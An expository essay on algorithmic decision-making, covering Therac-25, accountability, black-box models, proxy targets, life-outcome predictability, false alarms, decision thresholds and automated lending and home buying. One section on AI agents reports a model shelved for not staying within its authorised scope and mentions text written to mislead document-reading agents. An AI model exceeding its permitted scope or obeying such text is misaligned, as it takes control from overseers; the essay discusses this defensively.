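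But somebody has to notice the fault first. Nobody found a software error behind the Therac-25 overdoses until April 1986, ten months after the first known overdose. AECL, the manufacturer, had blamed an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, on a faulty switch. Although it had never reproduced the failure, it changed the design and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, later reported a suspected overdose, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. Faults in the Horizon accounting system persisted for years while the British Post Office prosecuted branch managers. Faulty trading code cost Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour.

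Corrections can fail too. Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing each flaw as it turned up did not make the Therac-25 safe. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failure gives confidence that it hasn't. So an organisation that defends its code by saying that an error can be fixed just once should be able to show how it looks for errors. At a minimum, it should regularly check a sample of refusals by hand and collect complaints from every office in one place.

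### Who answers for the result

Programmers often share a picture of a typed page which says that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision. The page supposedly comes from an internal IBM training course in 1979. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, collected what people know about it. He believes the picture first appeared on Twitter in February 2017. Someone had reportedly found the page among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. IBM's archivist searched several times without finding a copy, although branch offices often produced material that nobody archived. The page may be genuine, but there is no evidence that it was ever company policy.

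It is true that a program cannot lose its job or pay damages, so the prospect of either won't make it careful. But people choose the program, set its thresholds and decide where to use it, and a court or an employer can hold them responsible. After the first known Therac-25 overdose, the patient sued the hospital and AECL, and they settled. Human decision-makers don't always answer for their mistakes either. In the United States, for example, people generally cannot sue a judge over a ruling.

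Responsibility for software can be hard to pin down. A single programmer wrote the Therac-25's code over several years and left AECL in 1986. In one lawsuit, lawyers questioned AECL employees about him, and none could describe his education or experience. Solove and Matsumi point out more generally that people shape automated decisions at every stage, yet those affected often cannot see who those people are. An organisation can deal with much of this by naming, before the system starts, a person who has the power to switch it off and will answer for its errors, and by treating the system as not ready if nobody competent will take that job.

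Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, raised an objection that naming a manager does not answer. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not give computers tasks such as judging and psychotherapy, even if computers could perform them, because these tasks require wisdom and an understanding of human life that machines lack. He had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist largely by turning users' statements into questions, and was dismayed that some psychiatrists wanted to treat patients with such programs.

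Weizenbaum would object even to a program that made fewer mistakes than a person, so no accuracy study can refute him. His argument is persuasive for criminal sentencing, where part of the purpose is for another person to consider what the offender did and why. It is much less persuasive for determining whether someone earned more than $1,000 in a month.

### Reasons nobody can inspect

A black box model is one whose workings are secret or too complicated for a person to follow. Suppliers sometimes add a second, simpler program to explain its output. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that if the simple program always matched the complicated one, the simple program could replace it. If the two match in only 90 percent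 of cases, the explanations are wrong in the other 10 percent, and a claimant cannot tell whether the one she received is right.

Rudin recommends models that people can read from the start. She argues that they are usually about as accurate as more complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and past offences. One of her examples uses three rules to predict whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three. These rules did about as well as COMPAS, which is far more complicated. A defendant can check them against his own record and spot a wrong date of birth, or object to sex being a factor at all.

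Defenders of black boxes answer that people are black boxes too. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, describes experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues. Participants read about a decision on reoffending risk, a brain or body scan, or a job interview. They thought they understood the process better when a human expert made the decision than when an algorithm did. Participants who first had to explain how the decision would be made were less confident that they understood it, and their confidence fell more for the human than for the algorithm. In some scenarios the gap disappeared.

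These experiments show that the public overestimates how well it understands experts. The researchers also argue that experts can't explain themselves, but the experiments didn't test that. An examiner can at least answer questions at a hearing, even if her answer is partly a reconstruction. Software's advantage is that an auditor with access to it can run the same file a thousand times, changing one fact each time, and see what alters the result. Rudin's case is strong enough that before an agency buys a secret model, it should make the supplier prove that a readable one does worse. But her case doesn't justify going back to unaided examiners, whose thinking may be no easier to inspect.

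A writer for The Daily WTF, a website about software gone wrong, calls a related problem the "oracle effect". People tend to judge an answer by how elaborate the process behind it is rather than how well it works. The writer had built dashboards that turned business statistics into red, yellow and green lights. Over time the calculations became more convoluted until every light stayed green, because managers wanted to see green.

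The console at Tyler also displayed results without explaining them. After the first overdose, it showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units, though the operator had requested 202. According to Leveson and Turner, the centre had no manual that explained the message, and an AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose was either too high or too low. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to continue, and the machine fired again.

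The Daily WTF proposes that software offer arguments instead of conclusions, even if its code stays secret. That works well for fixed rules. A benefits system can list the earnings it counted, the limit and the regulation, and an examiner can check each of them. It works less well for a black box because, as Rudin objects, a convincing argument may have little to do with how the program reached its answer. A general warning is no substitute for specific reasons. Solove and Matsumi cite an experiment in which the warnings about COMPAS that Wisconsin's highest court requires had no significant effect on people's decisions.

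### Decisions with no correct answer

Solove and Matsumi object more broadly that many decisions about people have no correct answer for a program to find. Whether a defendant committed a crime is a matter of fact, but the right length of his sentence depends on what punishment is for. A program can estimate his risk of reoffending but cannot settle how much that risk should count, and even an accurate score may measure something other than what the judge has to decide. Solove and Matsumi fear that the score will crowd out mercy, context and anything else that is hard to measure.

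They use university admissions as an example. Dawes's formula was much better than the Oregon committee at predicting which students would impress their professors. But a university may also want a mix of interests and backgrounds, and an occasional exception for someone unusual. Adding up each applicant's scores separately won't produce that mix. The university can still use the formula for prediction, provided it first decides how much professors' ratings matter.

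In the essay, Solove and Matsumi argue against two common defences of automation, that people decide so badly that machines must be an improvement and that people and machines together do better than people alone. They cite studies against the second defence in which people overlooked an algorithm's errors or overruled it and became less accurate. They also see a conflict between the consistency an algorithm offers and the exceptions a human reviewer is there to make, and say policymakers seldom specify which should prevail.

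Solove and Matsumi's answer to the first defence is weaker. They argue that human and machine decisions are too different to compare, but a missed court date is the same event whether a person or a machine predicted it. They also argue that nobody can verify a prediction of reoffending, because the sentence changes what the offender does later. That is a real difficulty, but Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of a similar one in their bail study by comparing lenient and strict judges. An examiner with four minutes for each file also has little time for the compassion and attention to context that Solove and Matsumi value. Their case is best read as a demand that legislators and managers openly settle the aims of a decision before anyone builds a model for it.

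### Agents that may not follow instructions

A conventional program does what its code specifies, so when it goes wrong a programmer can look for the fault in the code or the specification. An AI agent might not keep to its instructions. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

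This weakens the argument that an organisation can fix a repeated error with a single correction. An instruction never to count back pay may work on most files and fail on some, and a programmer can't confirm the correction by checking a line of code. Test results also become outdated faster. Thirty thousand successful cases are evidence about one version of the model with one set of instructions and tools, and the supplier may replace that version next month.

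One of Parnas's objections also applies to agents, though mostly not to ordinary benefits software. He pointed out that an enemy could change its missiles and decoys on the day of battle, so the designers could not know what the program would face. Similarly, anyone can write text meant to mislead an agent that reads letters and uploaded documents, and people trying to cheat will look for wording that the testers never thought of.

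The Therac-20's protective circuits worked even though no one had found the bug, because they did not depend on the software being right. An agency can apply the same principle by letting an AI agent read claims and draft letters but giving it no permission to change a payment. Ordinary code that the agent cannot alter has to enforce that limit, because the agent may not follow an instruction to leave payments alone.

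## Check that the score answers the question being decided

The Therac-25 injured people because its program did something its makers never intended, but a statistical model can decide badly even when it works as intended. It may predict something other than the outcome that matters to the decision, or that outcome may be too unpredictable for any model. It may also be right about most people but wrong about most of those it flags. An agency can test for all of these faults, and most of the tests don't require access to the code.

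### A good prediction of the wrong thing

Many American health systems give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial product at a large academic hospital. The product automatically put forward patients whose risk scores were in the top 3 percent.

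The product predicted each patient's cost as a proxy target for their need for care. A proxy target is a measurable quantity that a model predicts in place of what the decision is about. Sick people usually cost more, and insurance records already contain the figures. But health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. In the researchers' sample of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, the Black patients averaged 58 percent more active chronic illnesses (1.90 against 1.20) but cost only 12 percent more ($8,442 a year against $7,540).

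At the score that triggered enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*, the algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found 48,772 chronic conditions among Black patients that the scores did not reflect.

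Retraining the model to predict a new target cut the bias by 84 percent, though news accounts differ on what that target was. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* mentions patients' biological data, while HealthExec describes a combination of health and cost.

The researchers found the fault by comparing patients with the same score on a separate measure of health. Checking the predictions against actual costs would not have exposed it, because the model was built to predict cost. An agency can likewise take a sample of its own cases and compare those with the same score on a separate measure. That measure will have flaws too. The programme was meant to find the patients who would benefit most from a nurse's attention, and a count of illnesses is a poor guide to who they are.

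Proxy targets are common. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists them for eight systems, including these four. ImpactPro is the product Obermeyer's team studied.

| System and decision | What the decision is about | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: release before trial | Risk before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool: whether to investigate a family | Child maltreatment | Placement in foster care, or multiple referrals, within two years |
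| Upstart: loans | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary |
| ImpactPro: extra medical care | Medical risk | Health-care costs |

In the child-protection example, officials help decide whether a child goes into foster care, so if they watch some families more closely than others, the model will partly predict which families they watch. Social Security's fast-track model has a milder version of this problem. It predicts whether a claim will succeed, which depends on the examiners as well as the claimant's health. An agency that refused claims based on the score would therefore repeat its examiners' past mistakes.

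### Labelling facts and judging violations

Software that judges whether someone broke a rule can go wrong because of the labels on its training examples. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, *Science Advances*, 2023) tested this with four invented rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules on dogs and a policy for online comments. The study collected 2,000 images or comments for each rule.

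For each item, twenty people who hadn't seen the rule noted whether certain features were present, such as a short skirt, and the researchers counted the item as a violation if it had any prohibited feature. Another twenty read the rule and said whether the item broke it. The two methods should agree, since the rule prohibited exactly those features.

People who judged violations directly found fewer of them. The gap averaged under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The differences were largest for disputed items. The two groups gave significantly different labels to 63 percent of the meal photographs on which the fact labellers often disagreed. Telling the fact labellers what setting the item was for, such as an office, did not close the gap.

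Models trained on the factual labels were harsher too, more often calling an item a violation when people judging by the rule had let it pass. Using those labels reduced accuracy about as much as discarding 50 to 95 percent of the training examples.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone, but they leave open which method is correct. A strict manager could say that the lenient labellers failed to apply the rule, but she could not then claim that a model trained on the factual labels reproduces her staff's judgment. The labellers were online workers applying made-up rules, so the gap may be much larger or smaller among fraud investigators. An agency can measure it by having its own staff judge a few hundred new cases outright and comparing the model's answers with theirs.

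### How predictable people's lives are

A model with the right target and the right labels may still predict poorly. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to find out how well anyone could predict life outcomes. The data came from a study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Researchers had recorded 12,942 variables on 4,242 families between the child's birth and age nine, using interviews, tests and home visits.

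The contestants predicted six outcomes for when the child was 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether the main caregiver had lost a job. They received the outcomes for half the families and built models to predict the rest. The organisers scored 160 teams on families whose outcomes no team had seen.

They measured accuracy with R², which is 0 for a model no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 for grades means the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is only about 11 percent smaller than if the model had predicted the average grade for every child. At 0.05, the improvement is under 3 percent.

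For comparison, the organisers fitted a simple regression with four predictors: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome, or a close proxy for it, when the child was nine. The best entries beat this regression only slightly, and many did worse. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so a more sophisticated method was unlikely to help much.

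In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. They split the average squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation among people who look identical in the data, while learning error is the model's mistake about the average for such people. One boy, whom the researchers call Charles, had predicted grades of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4 but reported 1.75. He was taking online classes from the basement that term and often played video games there, which no survey at age nine could have recorded. His grades recovered after his mother put a stop to the games.

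More cases reduce learning error but not irreducible error. More facts about each person can reduce irreducible error, but they give the model more to estimate, so learning error may rise. Lundberg and colleagues expect more accurate forecasts when the period covered is very short, or when a person's past outcome predicts the next one well. A bank predicting whether a customer will miss next month's payment should therefore predict more accurately than an agency predicting how a child's teenage years will go.

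The contest covered only six outcomes in one set of data, and predictions from other kinds of data may be more accurate. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) reports that predictions from essays by people born in Britain in 1958 were close to or better than those from genetic data or expert assessment. This is a reason to measure predictability for each task, though it doesn't show that a benefits agency could predict evictions from its files.

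### Whether a weak prediction is worth using

Wang and colleagues, who compiled the list of proxies, use the Fragile Families result in a wider argument against what they call predictive optimization, which is using machine learning to predict a person's future and making a decision about them based on that prediction. The definition excludes programs that apply a written eligibility rule or copy human graders. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 examples and studied eight in detail. They argue that such systems should be considered illegitimate unless the developer can justify them.

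Besides criticising proxy targets and poor accuracy, Wang and colleagues argue that a correct prediction may not show what to do. A model may correctly predict that a student will leave college, but tutoring won't keep her there if she is leaving to move to another city. The decision can also change the outcome, as when a lender charges a risky borrower more, which makes the loan harder to repay. People may also change their behaviour to get a better score. For example, a proposed score for allocating kidneys favoured patients likely to live longest after a transplant, which would have weakened younger patients' incentive to look after their failing kidneys.

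These faults are real, but the evidence that they are nearly universal is weaker. Wang's team chose the eight systems partly because their decisions were so serious. For one, a life insurance tool, their evidence for each of the seven flaws they looked for was only partial or circumstantial. They attribute such gaps partly to companies' secrecy. They say that redesign cannot easily remove the flaws, yet changing the target removed most of the measured bias in the health-care case.

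Even a weak model can be worth using if it improves on the present process. Suppose 600 of 10,000 families will be evicted next year, and a city can offer rent advice to 1,000. If it chooses at random, it will reach about 60 of the 600. If a weak model picks out 1,000 families with a 20 percent risk, while the rest average about 4 percent, the city will reach 200, more than three times as many for the same money. The model's R² would be only about 0.04, no better than the poorer results in the Fragile Families contest.

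The other 800 families who receive advice would have avoided eviction without it, so advising them wastes some money but hurts nobody. If landlords used the same score to refuse tenancies, those 800 families would lose homes they could have kept. Wang and colleagues accept that imposing a burden requires more justification than offering an opportunity. Their presumption against prediction is persuasive for jail or child removal, but too strong for rationed help, because the city has to choose somehow which families to help.

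The city should still compare the model with more than random choice. A simple rule, such as giving priority to families already behind with rent, might do just as well and would be easier to explain. Wang's team also suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, which would at least make clear how little anyone can predict. In the bail study, Kleinberg and colleagues compared ways of choosing whom to jail but left out helping defendants get to court, which might reduce missed appearances without jailing anyone.

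### Rare targets and false alarms

How many people a model wrongly flags depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose an agency receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 20,000 (2 percent) are fraudulent. Its detector catches 80 percent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Honest | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
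| Total | 65,000 | 935,000 | 1,000,000 |

The detector flags 65,000 people, of whom 16,000 committed fraud. Its precision, the share of flagged people who committed fraud, is therefore about 25 percent, so about three out of four people it flags are innocent. A supplier could still truthfully advertise that it classifies 94.7 percent of all claims correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would be correct on 98 percent.

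Catching more fraud would barely improve precision. If the detector caught every fraudulent claim but still flagged 5 percent of honest ones, precision would rise only to 29 percent. Halving the wrong flags instead, to 2.5 percent of honest claims, would raise it to about 40 percent, because honest claimants far outnumber fraudulent ones. Anyone buying software to flag welfare fraud should ask for the false-positive rate before the detection rate.

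Precision also changes when another office uses the same detector. It is 64 percent if 10 percent of that office's claims are fraudulent, but about 3 percent if only 0.2 percent are. Wang and colleagues report a similar problem with the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool built on 1.5 million cases from about 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that use the tool, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the cases used to build it, so its risk thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.

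### When a score justifies acting

An agency doesn't need certainty before it acts, but it does need a threshold. Let p be the probability that a claim is fraudulent. If the agency acts and the claim is fraudulent, it gains a benefit B compared with doing nothing. If the claim is honest, acting causes a harm C. The expected benefit of acting is pB and the expected harm is (1 − p)C, so acting is worthwhile when

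pB > (1 − p)C.

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and therefore

p > C/(B + C).

Suppose stopping a fraud saves $3,000 after costs, and investigating an honest claim wastes $500 of staff time. The agency should investigate a claim when the chance of fraud is above 500/3,500, or about 14 percent. The average flagged claim in the example has a 25 percent chance of being fraudulent, so it is worth investigating.

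That calculation leaves out harm to the person under investigation. Suppose the agency suspends payments while it investigates, so an honest family pays rent late and has to borrow, and the agency values that harm at $2,500. C rises to $3,000 and the threshold to 50 percent. The average flagged claim no longer justifies the suspension, even though the detector is as accurate as before.

Changing the action can help more than improving the model. If a letter asking for a payslip costs the agency and an honest claimant $100 in total, and the benefit is the same, the threshold for sending it is about 3 percent. A score of 25 percent can therefore justify a letter but not a suspended payment.

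The formula also applies to refusals. If an agency considers one wrongful refusal as harmful as five wrongful awards, then C = 5 and B = 1, and it should refuse a claim only if the chance that the person doesn't qualify is above five in six. The lenient labellers in the *Science Advances* study may have made a similar adjustment. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that the labellers gave false positives more weight when judging a violation.

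The rule works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated. For example, about a quarter of the claims it scores at 25 percent must turn out to be fraudulent. Somebody also has to put a value on the harm to honest claimants, even if it is hard to estimate, because leaving it out has the same effect as setting it at zero.

### What to check, in order

The agency should check the prediction target first, because improving a model doesn't help if it predicts the wrong thing. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, propose putting such questions about the predictive task and its data in writing. The agency should write down what the decision is about, what the model predicts and how the two could differ, then use a separate measure to compare people with equal scores. If those people differ greatly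 on that measure, the agency can stop before paying for anything else.

Someone should then list who is missing from the data and what was already being done for the people in it. Upstart, for instance, has default data only for people who received loans. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that rated asthma patients as less likely to be readmitted because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk. A hospital that used the score to decide who needed less care would have taken away the treatment that made these patients' scores low.

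Then the agency should test accuracy on later cases, such as by fitting the model to claims up to 2024 and testing it on claims from 2025. A test on a random sample of old cases is easier to pass, because those cases come from the same period as the ones used to fit the model. The agency should also test the model where it will be used. The health software company Epic claimed that its tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the chance that a patient who develops the condition scores higher than one who doesn't, so guessing gets 0.5. A 2021 study cited by Wang's team found an AUC of 0.63, after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool. Salganik and colleagues recommend asking whether the model is accurate enough for its intended use, whether it beats a simple model or an expert, and whether any gain justifies the extra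 cost.

The agency must count errors separately for each group and decide which errors matter most. Suppose a calibrated model gives everyone a risk of either 60 or 10 percent, and the agency flags those at 60. In one group of 1,000 people, 500 get the high score. Of the 650 in that group who will not do what the model predicts, 200, or 31 percent, are wrongly flagged. In another group of 1,000, only 100 get the high score, and 40 of the 850 who will not do it, or about 5 percent, are wrongly flagged. A score of 60 means the same risk in both groups, but people who will not do what the model predicts are over six times as likely to be flagged in the first. When base rates differ, a calibrated model that makes mistakes generally cannot avoid such gaps. Before accepting a gap as unavoidable, the agency should check whether the base rates measure the behavior itself or a proxy such as arrests,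 which partly reflect where police patrol.

The last check is for drift, and it has to continue for as long as the system runs. Even if the mix of applicants doesn't change, the same facts about them can come to predict different outcomes. A borrower's income may predict repayment well until interest rates jump, and Upstart warns that its models may not stay accurate in a bad economy. Companies that buy houses based on price forecasts, as Zillow did, face the same risk.

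A model can also cause drift through its own decisions. If investigators visit only flagged claimants, the next round of training data will contain few frauds of the kinds the model misses, and the new model will mostly flag the same kinds as before. To guard against this, the agency can investigate a random sample of all claims, flagged or not. Suppose it checks 1,000 claims each quarter and the model's probabilities for them add up to 20 frauds. If those probabilities were accurate, investigators would find 35 or more frauds less than two times in a thousand. If they do find 35, the agency should stop relying on its threshold until it has refitted the model.

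## Lending, insurance and house buying: what automation did

Lenders can run most of the previous section's checks as part of their normal business, because repayment is a clear outcome that they already record. Within finance, algorithms have done best against people in consumer lending. House buying and health insurance lack some of the conditions that made automation work for loans.

### From loan officers to scores

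In the early 1990s, most American mortgage applications still went to an underwriter, an employee who judges a loan's risk by comparing the file with written guidelines. One serious weakness often meant a "knock-out", according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006).

A credit score replaces part of that judgment. Analysts study many old loans to see which borrowers fell behind, then assign points to facts in the credit record, such as missed payments, according to how well each one predicts that a borrower will fall behind. An automated underwriting system combines the score with facts about the loan, such as the size of the down payment. Because the system adds all these factors together, a strength in one can offset a weakness in another.

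Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, released a statistical system called Loan Prospector in 1995. For most loans it returned "accept" or "caution", and a caution sent the file to a human underwriter. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) reports that manual guidelines usually limited debt payments to 36 percent of income, while Loan Prospector accepted some borrowers at up to 72 percent if they had strong credit, a large down payment or substantial savings. Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac's rival, released a system that at first mostly automated its existing manual rules. By 2023, lenders used the two companies' systems for about two-thirds of new US mortgages.

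### Freddie Mac's program against underwriters

Gates, Perry and Zorn tested Loan Prospector on nearly 1,000 mortgages that Freddie Mac had bought in 1995 under an affordable housing scheme. Underwriters had already rated the loans by hand. The researchers ran the same files through a copy of the program and followed repayment until 2001. *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) reprints the results. The last column gives the rate at which borrowers fell 90 days behind, with the average for all the loans set at 1.

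| Program's rating | Underwriters' rating | Share of loans | Relative delinquency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 |
| Accept | Caution | 20.8% | 0.21 |
| Caution | Accept | 27.5% | 1.75 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 |

The program and the underwriters disagreed on almost half the loans, and the program was right far more often. With the rows combined, the loans the underwriters accepted had a delinquency rate about 1.03 times the average, and those they marked "caution" had a rate about 0.96 times the average. Their ratings had practically no predictive value in this sample.

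The comparison may be somewhat unfair to them. It included only loans that lenders had made, so a borrower who got a mortgage despite a caution may have had some reassuring quality that the rating did not record. Freddie Mac's staff also ran the study on the company's own product. But the gap between the two groups in dispute is more than eightfold and statistically significant.

A version of the program from 2000 accepted 87 percent of the same loans, while the 1995 version accepted 45 percent. The delinquency rate among accepted loans rose from 0.21 to about 0.70 times the average. Acceptance rates rose most for low- and moderate-income households, and Gates and colleagues present the higher rates as a benefit of better prediction. Some of the increase must also have come from Freddie Mac choosing a threshold that accepted more risk.

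### A randomised trial on car loans

A large US car lender ran a better experiment from 2013, randomly assigning each application to a human underwriter or to a program that replaced the underwriter entirely. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) analysed the roughly 140,000 loans that resulted from about two million applications.

The program's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit than loans decided by people. Their default rate was 1.6 percentage points, or 6.8 percent, lower than the human rate of about 23.5 percent. Their interest rates were also 0.44 percentage points higher, so part of the extra profit came from borrowers paying more interest.

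The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that the program and the underwriters in this trial performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did worse than the program on risky and complex ones. This is nearly the opposite of what you would expect from the argument, often made, that software should handle routine cases and leave difficult ones to experts.

The underwriters' pay may explain some of that. Indarte (2021), discussing *Rise of the Machines*, notes that they earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment based on how their loans performed. The lender charged risky borrowers a higher interest rate if the loan exceeded 125 percent of the car's value, which made its offer less likely to win the business. Underwriters approved unusually many loans just below that limit. After three years, the default rate on such loans was 8 percentage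 points lower when the program had approved them. Indarte asks whether complex loans are easier for underwriters to manipulate. If so, the lender could have got some of the improvement by changing how it paid underwriters.

### When the economy changed

The trial covered fairly stable years, whereas *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) examines automated car lending after COVID-19 arrived. It uses about 180,000 loans from the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen. Both lenders were more likely to let software decide an application once the borrower's credit score passed certain thresholds. At Nissan, for example, the chance of an automated decision jumped by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. Borrowers just above and just below 720 are much alike, so a difference in their default rates can reveal the effect of automation.

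Khoei finds no significant difference before the pandemic, but estimates that afterwards automated loans were 14.3 percentage points more likely to default within three years. That figure is hard to take at face value, since only 2.7 percent of loans in the sample defaulted in that time. Taking the thresholds together, passing one raised the chance of automation by only about 8.5 percentage points. The method therefore has to multiply a small difference in defaults, along with any error in it, more than tenfold.

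The direction of the result is more credible than its size. Lenders that had automated fully also did worse than those that had kept some underwriters, especially with poorer borrowers. Underwriters had responded to the crisis with smaller loans and shorter terms, while the programs had been trained on years without a similar crisis. Lenders with both tried to send more applications to their underwriters, but had too few of them to shift many. A lender that plans to rely on underwriters in a crisis has to keep enough of them employed beforehand.

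### Approval and price by race

Lending discrimination is difficult to measure because a gap in approvals or interest rates might reflect a difference in risk. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues avoided this problem in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024) by studying the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent to small American businesses during the pandemic. The government guaranteed the loans in full and fixed their terms, so lenders had no financial reason to care whether businesses would repay.

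Black-owned firms received 26.5 percent of the loans from financial technology companies (fintechs), whose processing was the most automated, and 3.3 percent of those from small banks. Much of that gap arose because fintechs made smaller loans and lent in places with few bank branches. The effect of automation is clearer among small banks that automated during the programme. The share of their loans going to Black-owned firms rose by 6 percentage points from 4.4 percent, relative to similar banks that did not automate.

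Howell and colleagues also had about 280,000 applications that an online marketplace had distributed to lenders almost at random. Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely than others to get a loan from a conventional lender, but there was no gap at the fintechs. Being sent to a conventional lender also made Black-owned firms more likely to get no loan at all. One of the researchers worked for a company that sells document-processing software to lenders and supplied some of the data, so a replication would be useful. The software checked payrolls and processed forms but did not predict who would repay, so the study cannot show that credit-scoring models treat people equally.

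Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, found that Latino and Black borrowers paid higher interest rates on mortgages than others of equal risk, at a total cost of over $450 million a year. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac cover the credit losses on mortgages they guarantee, and they charge for this mainly by credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. Two borrowers in the same band therefore present the lender with about the same credit risk, and a difference in their interest rates needs another explanation. The gap on these loans was similar at fintechs and other lenders, but it was smaller at fintechs for some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

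An earlier version, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues' working paper (2019), estimated the average difference in interest rates on home-purchase mortgages at 0.079 percentage points, or about $200 a year on a $250,000 loan. It also estimated that lenders rejected between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015 because of discrimination, and it found no discrimination in fintechs' approvals. The published paper's abstract leaves out the approval finding, so that finding deserves less weight than the one on interest rates.

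Automation seems to have reduced discrimination where staff had been choosing whom to serve, but seems to have done less to reduce discrimination in what borrowers paid. One possible reason is that a pricing program can learn which customers are unlikely to shop around and charge them more, even without data on their race. To check whether its software is fair, a lender therefore has to compare interest rates as well as approvals.

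### Why loans suit automation, and who bears the harm

A big lender has the data to improve its model and a strong reason to do so. It handles hundreds of thousands of applications that contain much the same facts, finds out within a few years which borrowers defaulted, and loses money on those it should have refused.

That reason is much weaker for wrongful refusals. When a lender turns down a reliable borrower, it misses a profit that never appears in its accounts, while she may go without the car she needs to get to work. Jansen and colleagues could compare the loans that the program and the underwriters made, but not the good borrowers that each turned away, which is the selective labels problem from the bail studies.

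A lender can reduce the problem by approving a small random share of applicants just below its cut-off. If they repay about as often as those just above it, the lender can safely lower the cut-off. Some of these extra loans will default, so a lender content with its profits has little incentive to run the experiment.

Some harm also falls on people who never applied. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared the first lenders to adopt Loan Prospector with the first to adopt Fannie Mae's system, which had not yet changed the lending rules. Loan Prospector raised the share of mortgages above two and a half times the borrower's income by about 2 percentage points, from 22 percent. House prices rose by an extra 1.8 percent over three years where its early users' market share was one standard deviation higher. Prices in different places also moved together more closely when their lenders used the same system.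 A bank could check every prediction of default and still miss these harms, because they fall on later house buyers and other lenders.

### Zillow's house prices

Zillow, an American property website, started buying houses in 2018. It used software to help estimate what a house would sell for after repairs, then made the owner a quick cash offer based on that estimate. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032. That November it told shareholders that it had paid more for many of them than it now expected to get back, wrote down their value by $304 million and announced that it would close the business. The division lost about $881 million in 2021.

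Part of the trouble was drift. Zillow needed months to repair and resell a house, so its forecast had to stay accurate for that long. American house prices rose exceptionally fast in the first half of 2021 and then more slowly, so a forecast that assumed the spring's growth would continue into the autumn was too high. An error of 5 percent on a $400,000 house is $20,000, which wipes out the profit of a business that hopes to make 2 or 3 percent on each sale. Zillow had also been buying quickly, so the same error affected thousands of houses before many of the sales that would have revealed it had taken place.

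Sellers also know things about their houses that aren't in a model's data. Suppose 100 houses look identical in the data, but half are worth $420,000 and the other half are worth $380,000 because they have damp walls or a noisy neighbour. A model that values them all at $400,000 is right on average. If Zillow offers that price, owners of the better houses refuse and owners of the worse ones accept, so Zillow loses $20,000 on every house it buys. Real sellers are less well informed, and some will take a low offer to avoid viewings. But the model would still perform worse on the houses Zillow bought than in a test on all houses sold in a city.

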